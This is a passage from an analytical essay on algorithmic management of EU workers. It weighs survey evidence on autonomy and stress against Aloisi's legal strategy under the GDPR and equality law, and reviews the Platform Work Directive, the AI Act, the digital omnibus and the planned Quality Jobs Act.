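Across the EU as a whole, workers under algorithmic management have slightly less autonomy than other workers, as might be expected if software enlarges employer powers, but the difference is tiny. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped the eight practices into "algorithmic direction", which is mainly about schedules and instructions, and "algorithmic evaluation", which is mainly about rankings and rewards. Each had a correlation of −0.04 with autonomy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Each was therefore associated with about 0.16% of the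 variation in autonomy, which is the square of the correlation. The correlation with stress was 0.03 for direction and −0.01 for evaluation.

Working conditions are worse for people who face several practices at once. About 2% of EU workers, or three to four million people, reported algorithmic direction and evaluation as well as digital monitoring of their physical presence and computer activity. Their autonomy was 0.27 standard deviations below the average and their stress 0.21 above it. If autonomy follows a bell curve, the typical worker in this group has less of it than about 60% of all workers. Another 7%, mostly in sectors such as transport and mining, reported physical monitoring and algorithmic direction, and their conditions were also worse. The 9% who reported computer monitoring and algorithmic evaluation, often in finance, showed no clear harm.

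Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026) examined individual practices in the same survey. They found that software control over the pace of work and how workers carry out tasks had the strongest links with reduced discretion and intensified work. Workers under algorithmic management also had less chance to take breaks, and those subject to more practices tended to have more negative outcomes.

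None of this proves that software caused the harm. The most heavily managed 2% also earn 0.44 standard deviations less than average and have spent less time with their employer. Firms may use these tools mainly in jobs that were already stressful and closely supervised. The first AIM-WORK results are simple correlations that don't adjust for sector or occupation, and the researchers say these can't establish causal links. To establish them, a study would have to follow the same workers before and after their employer introduced a system, preferably alongside similar workers whose employer didn't.

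### Do national institutions already contain the effect?

Regional differences are the hardest finding to reconcile with a general theory of amplified power. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) used AIM-WORK to compare countries. They found that some combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management go with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe. Results in western member states were generally neutral. They argue that labour market institutions explain the difference.

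If they are right, Aloisi's controlling factors still work in much of the EU. The GDPR and the equality directives apply in both Warsaw and Amsterdam, so the text of EU law can't explain the contrast. National differences might explain it, for example in the strength of works councils, collective agreements or labour inspectors. The logistics negotiations Krzywdzinski describes show one way such differences could matter.

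This is still an inference from a geographic pattern, and the regions also differ in wages, industries and how easily workers can find another job, any of which might matter. The evidence on unions is ambiguous too. Algorithmic management is slightly more common where a union is present, even after Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues allow for company size and occupation. Unions might accept the tools and negotiate over their use, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that they do.

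The western results are compatible with Aloisi's interviews in Italy and Spain, even though his interviewees described pressure and lost discretion. The average can be neutral even if a minority of firms are badly run, and Aloisi's own finding about organisational structure suggests that the link between tools and working conditions would be weak. The Bologna case is also consistent with the western results, because Deliveroo's couriers largely worked outside Italy's well-developed labour institutions.

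Aloisi could also answer that the surveys measure the wrong thing. His claim is about what employers can do, while questions about stress and autonomy measure what they have done so far. Marta's chain would have the same power over her even if it had never used the score to cut her hours. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his thesis harder to test, because neither good nor bad working conditions would count against it. A fairer test would examine whether the limits hold when an employer uses the power. A comparison of Spain and Poland would be a good start, because both have high rates of algorithmic management and many temporary workers, but only Poland is in the region where the harms are concentrated.

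## The legal limits Aloisi proposes and what EU law has adopted

In the 2024 journal article, Aloisi explains how workers could enforce the existing limits. He wants lawyers to combine data protection, equality law and collective labour law, which they usually keep separate, and to use them before a system does damage. A works council could follow the plan step by step. The one in Marta's supermarket chain, for example, could use it to uncover the reliability score.

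### Making the employer describe the system

The council would start with the data protection impact assessment, a written risk assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR requires before high-risk processing of personal data begins. The employer must describe the system and its purpose, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and identify the risks and how it will address them. Aloisi counts discrimination among those risks. He adds that the employer must keep the assessment up to date, so the chain should have revised it when the vendor added the score.

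The chain must carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 even if the store manager's weekly click takes Marta's roster outside Article 22, because Article 35 also covers decisions that aren't "solely" automated. Where appropriate, the chain must also ask workers or their representatives for their views.

Aloisi writes that the assessment is "meant to be accessible by default". This is optimistic, because the GDPR doesn't oblige an employer to publish it or give it to the works council. He also sees that an employer could use the assessment to defend itself, by noting early on that a neutral rule may hurt some group and preparing the justification it will later give in court.

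### Finding out what counts, and how much

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR give workers rights to information, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Aloisi follows the guidelines of the EU's data protection regulators and interprets this phrase to include the factors in a decision and their weights. Marta needs to know that she loses three times as many points for declining work on a Sunday as on a Tuesday. She would learn little from the source code, which the employer can usually keep secret.

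But employers' duty to provide this information is clear only for decisions covered by Article 22, and Aloisi concedes that the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract is likely to limit that article's use at work. A chain with 400 shops, for example, could argue that it needs automatic rosters to manage thousands of employment contracts.

The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened this step in two cases about credit checks. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that invokes trade secrets has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. If judges apply *SCHUFA*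 to rosters, a manager's click to approve a roster will do much less to exempt it from the rules on automated decisions.

### Moving the burden of proof

Under the EU's equality directives, a worker has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it didn't discriminate or, if the discrimination is indirect, that its rule is justified. Aloisi therefore prefers to argue about a system's effects, because the worker then doesn't have to show how the program, a "black box" to outsiders, works.

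Marta's union could compare how many hours men and women lost after declining Sunday shifts. Aloisi cites *Danfoss*, a 1989 Danish pay case. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women in a relatively large group earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

An employer's silence can also support a discrimination claim. Galina Meister met the requirements for a job at a German company but was turned down. In 2012 the Court held that she had no right to see the company's information about the recruitment, but that a refusal to give any access could be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Aloisi extends this to employers who stonewall a GDPR access request. The extension is his own, and silence alone does not prove discrimination, but the risk that it could count as evidence gives the chain a reason to answer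 Marta.

Two other judgments extend the protection of equality law to more people. In *Coleman* (2008), a mother complained that her employer had treated her worse because her son was disabled. The Court held that the ban on direct disability discrimination can cover such treatment even when the worker isn't disabled herself. Lawyers call this discrimination by association.

*CHEZ* (2015) was about a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters unusually high in a district where many Roma lived. The complainant, who ran a shop there, wasn't Roma, but the Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. It left the Bulgarian judges to decide whether the company had discriminated. Aloisi uses the case to support a claim of discrimination by proxy, in which a neutral trait such as an address stands in for a protected one. Hiring software could use a postcode as such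 a proxy.

Marta can rely on *Coleman* only in part. Her complaint is about indirect discrimination, because the chain marks down everybody who declines Sundays, whatever the reason. In *Bervidi* (2025), the Court extended protection against indirect discrimination to a station worker who wanted fixed hours to care for her severely disabled son. Marta cares for a parent, so a judge would have to extend that protection to workers in her position, and could do so only if her father meets the legal definition of disability.

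Software can also sort people by traits that no equality directive mentions. Aloisi's example is a program that penalises applicants with an outdated browser because it infers that they are using a public library in a particular neighbourhood. These applicants have no claim unless they can connect the penalty to a protected ground such as ethnic origin. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on any ground "such as" those it lists, and Aloisi thinks courts could read the list as open, though he admits that the Court of Justice seems reluctant to. Marta probably has no equality claim over the resignation forecast, because answering messages slowly at night isn't a protected characteristic.

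### Acting as a group

Marta's access request gives her only her own data, but her place in the queue also depends on data about Jonas and everyone else. Aloisi regards this as a basic flaw in individual rights. Software rates workers by comparing them, so one worker's data reveals little. He expects strategies based on these rights to fail if workers use them only individually and defensively.

Representatives can pool the files and go to court. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a worker authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on her behalf. Aloisi adds that unions can act without a worker's authorisation, though this is true only where national law allows it. In the Amsterdam litigation, Uber argued unsuccessfully that access requests coordinated by a union abused the right of access.

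Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries adopt more specific rules on employee data, by law or collective agreement. Aloisi's best example comes from Italy, where the data protection authority issued orders against the Italian operations of Glovo and Deliveroo in June and July 2021. The authority read Article 88 as a link to Italy's Workers' Statute, which requires companies to involve worker representatives, or failing that an administrative body, before introducing technology that could monitor staff. A company that skips this step therefore also risks breaching the GDPR, which carries much larger fines. But this works only in countries that already have such a rule. In Spain, companies must tell worker representatives which parameters their decision-making software uses, so a Spanish works council could examine Marta's score more directly.

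Finally, Aloisi wants workers' representatives to help design the software. They know which measurements are misleading, and he expects workers to game a system less if they helped choose what it measures. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are a small sample, but the result suggests that employers don't have to choose between job quality and productivity.

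This step depends more than the other three on power that workers already have, so it is likely to achieve more in countries with codetermination than in those that only require consultation.

### From better enforcement to new law

In 2019 Aloisi and Gramano asked whether workplace surveillance required new legislation or whether better enforcement would be enough. In the 2024 article, Aloisi leaned towards enforcement. He wrote that workers "are not defenceless" and thought courts and regulators could adapt the existing rules. In a later piece, written after the EU had adopted the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, he repeated the phrase but also saw momentum for a dedicated law on workers' digital rights.

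In *From 'general' to 'context-specific' data protection for workers* (2025), Aloisi and his co-authors argued for an employment-specific framework that joins data protection to labour law. In a chapter published the same year, Aloisi and De Stefano criticised the "illusion of procedural compliance", in which an employer can complete every assessment and hold every meeting while workers gain no influence over the system.

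Aloisi had already made much of this criticism in 2024. He warned against treating impact assessments as a box-ticking exercise, called data protection law partly ill-suited to the workplace and insisted on collective action. At that time he relied mainly on unions, judges and regulators to make fuller use of existing rules, but he now wants legislators to write new ones.

Aloisi's view of who needs help has also shifted. In *De-gigging the labour market*, Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek (2022) judged that the draft platform directive would give platform workers protection close to what ordinary employees already had. Four years later, Aloisi wants to extend the directive's lessons to those employees.

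However, the new demands remain largely procedural. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to disclose their systems and criteria, assess the risks before and during use, and provide independent human review. Marta's chain could do all of this and still keep the Sunday penalty. Other demands would restrict employers more directly, such as bans on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They also want collective bargaining to cover whether and how an employer introduces a system, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence.

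### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains the EU's first algorithmic-transparency duties, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*. Aloisi and his co-authors describe it as a "targeted refinement of the GDPR". It closes several of the gaps that weaken his four steps:

| Issue | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered by the right to an explanation | Those based solely on automated processing | Also those that software merely supports |
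| Impact assessment | No duty to give it to worker representatives | The platform must give it to them |
| Closing a worker's account | Software may decide in some cases | A person must decide |
| Data on emotions and private conversations | No outright ban | The platform may not process them |

Most of these rules also protect genuinely self-employed people. That solves part of the problem Aloisi identified of companies exercising an employer's authority without accepting an employer's duties. A platform can still rank its couriers, but it has to tell them the main criteria and give reasons for its most serious decisions.

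None of this helps Marta, because a supermarket isn't a digital labour platform. A courier who delivers the chain's groceries through an app could demand an explanation, but the cashier who packed them could not. In *Compliance and enforcement of workers’ rights in the age of AI*, Gaudio (2026) calls the directive the most advanced example so far but similarly objects to rules that depend on the type of technology rather than on what managers do with it.

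Even platform workers are still waiting for the directive's protections in most member states. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write it into national law. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists alongside them. About half of the others were debating bills. In Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states had recently asked the government to draft a law, as Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, wrote in November.

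The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. A courier in Berlin can't yet sue a platform for breaking it, although German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

The AI Act covers ordinary workplaces and classes many systems for hiring, allocating tasks and evaluating workers as high-risk. When the Act was still a draft, Aloisi worried that providers would mostly check their own systems. He also worried that companies might use the Act to challenge stricter national labour rules, because it is a law on the EU's internal market.

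The first worry was justified, because under the final text the provider of a typical workplace system assesses its conformity without an outside inspector. The second is now much weaker, because Article 2(11) expressly lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better. The Act also leaves a gap by covering only software that meets its definition of AI. Marta's score may fall outside that definition if it is a fixed formula that deducts three points for each declined Sunday.

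Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, which may include their voices, except for medical or safety purposes. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for workplace systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A works council should check which date applies before relying on the duties.

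The postponement was part of one of the two "digital omnibus" proposals to simplify the EU's digital rules. The other would amend the GDPR and weaken Aloisi's strategy at several points. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* explains that, under this proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would widen the exception that Aloisi already considered a weakness, although workers would keep the right to human intervention.

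The same proposal would make the definition of personal data depend on who holds the data. Wolters Kluwer fears that software vendors could then train their products on workers' data outside the GDPR. This seems plausible if the vendor receives coded records it can't trace to anyone, but not if it receives Marta's name with her shifts.

The Commission also wants to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Aloisi's plan uses access requests to build discrimination claims, so employers could again argue, as Uber did unsuccessfully in Amsterdam, that such requests are an abuse. But the proposal would make the first step of his plan easier by introducing a common template for impact assessments and EU-wide lists of the processing that requires one.

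### The employers' case and the Quality Jobs Act

According to Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek, employers' organisations and platforms agreed during the Commission's 2021 consultation on platform work that algorithms should be understandable and overseen by humans, and that workers need a way to seek redress. But they maintained that existing law already guaranteed this sufficiently. Unions replied that the GDPR's rights were too general for platform workers and that the draft AI Act didn't fit employment relations. In its impact assessment, the Commission largely sided with the unions and found that platform workers lacked sufficient protection.

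That finding is not conclusive for ordinary employees, because the same impact assessment called algorithmic management a "quasi-specific" challenge of platform work that was less common elsewhere. Employers could fairly cite this against a law for all workplaces, though it is less convincing now that the AIM-WORK survey has found automatic rosters to be fairly common.

The employers' best evidence against more rules may be Aloisi's own 2024 article, which lists many remedies that workers already have. The regional differences in AIM-WORK also support the employers' case, because if the same EU law is associated with harm in some countries and not in others, better enforcement might achieve more than additional rules. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek themselves warned that the platform directive could overlap with other laws and add to legal uncertainty.

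Aloisi and De Stefano reply that an employer can comply fully with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. This is convincing about the GDPR, because a transparent score can still be harsh, but less so about existing law as a whole. Health and safety law already obliges employers to deal with risks from excessive pressure, and the 2019 directive regulates unpredictable schedules. The stronger case for new law is that a general duty to disclose the criteria would help Marta use rights she already has.

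The Commission has been preparing such a law, the Quality Jobs Act, with a planned chapter on algorithmic management. On 1 December 2026, 800 workers rallied in Brussels to influence it, according to the construction unions' federation EFBWW. Their main demands were limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections, rather than rules on algorithmic management. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported on 7 December that unions wanted the Commission to rework the text and that publication was due on 15 December.

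Publication would only start the legislative process, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on the text. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, new rules for Marta's employer would be due at the end of 2031.
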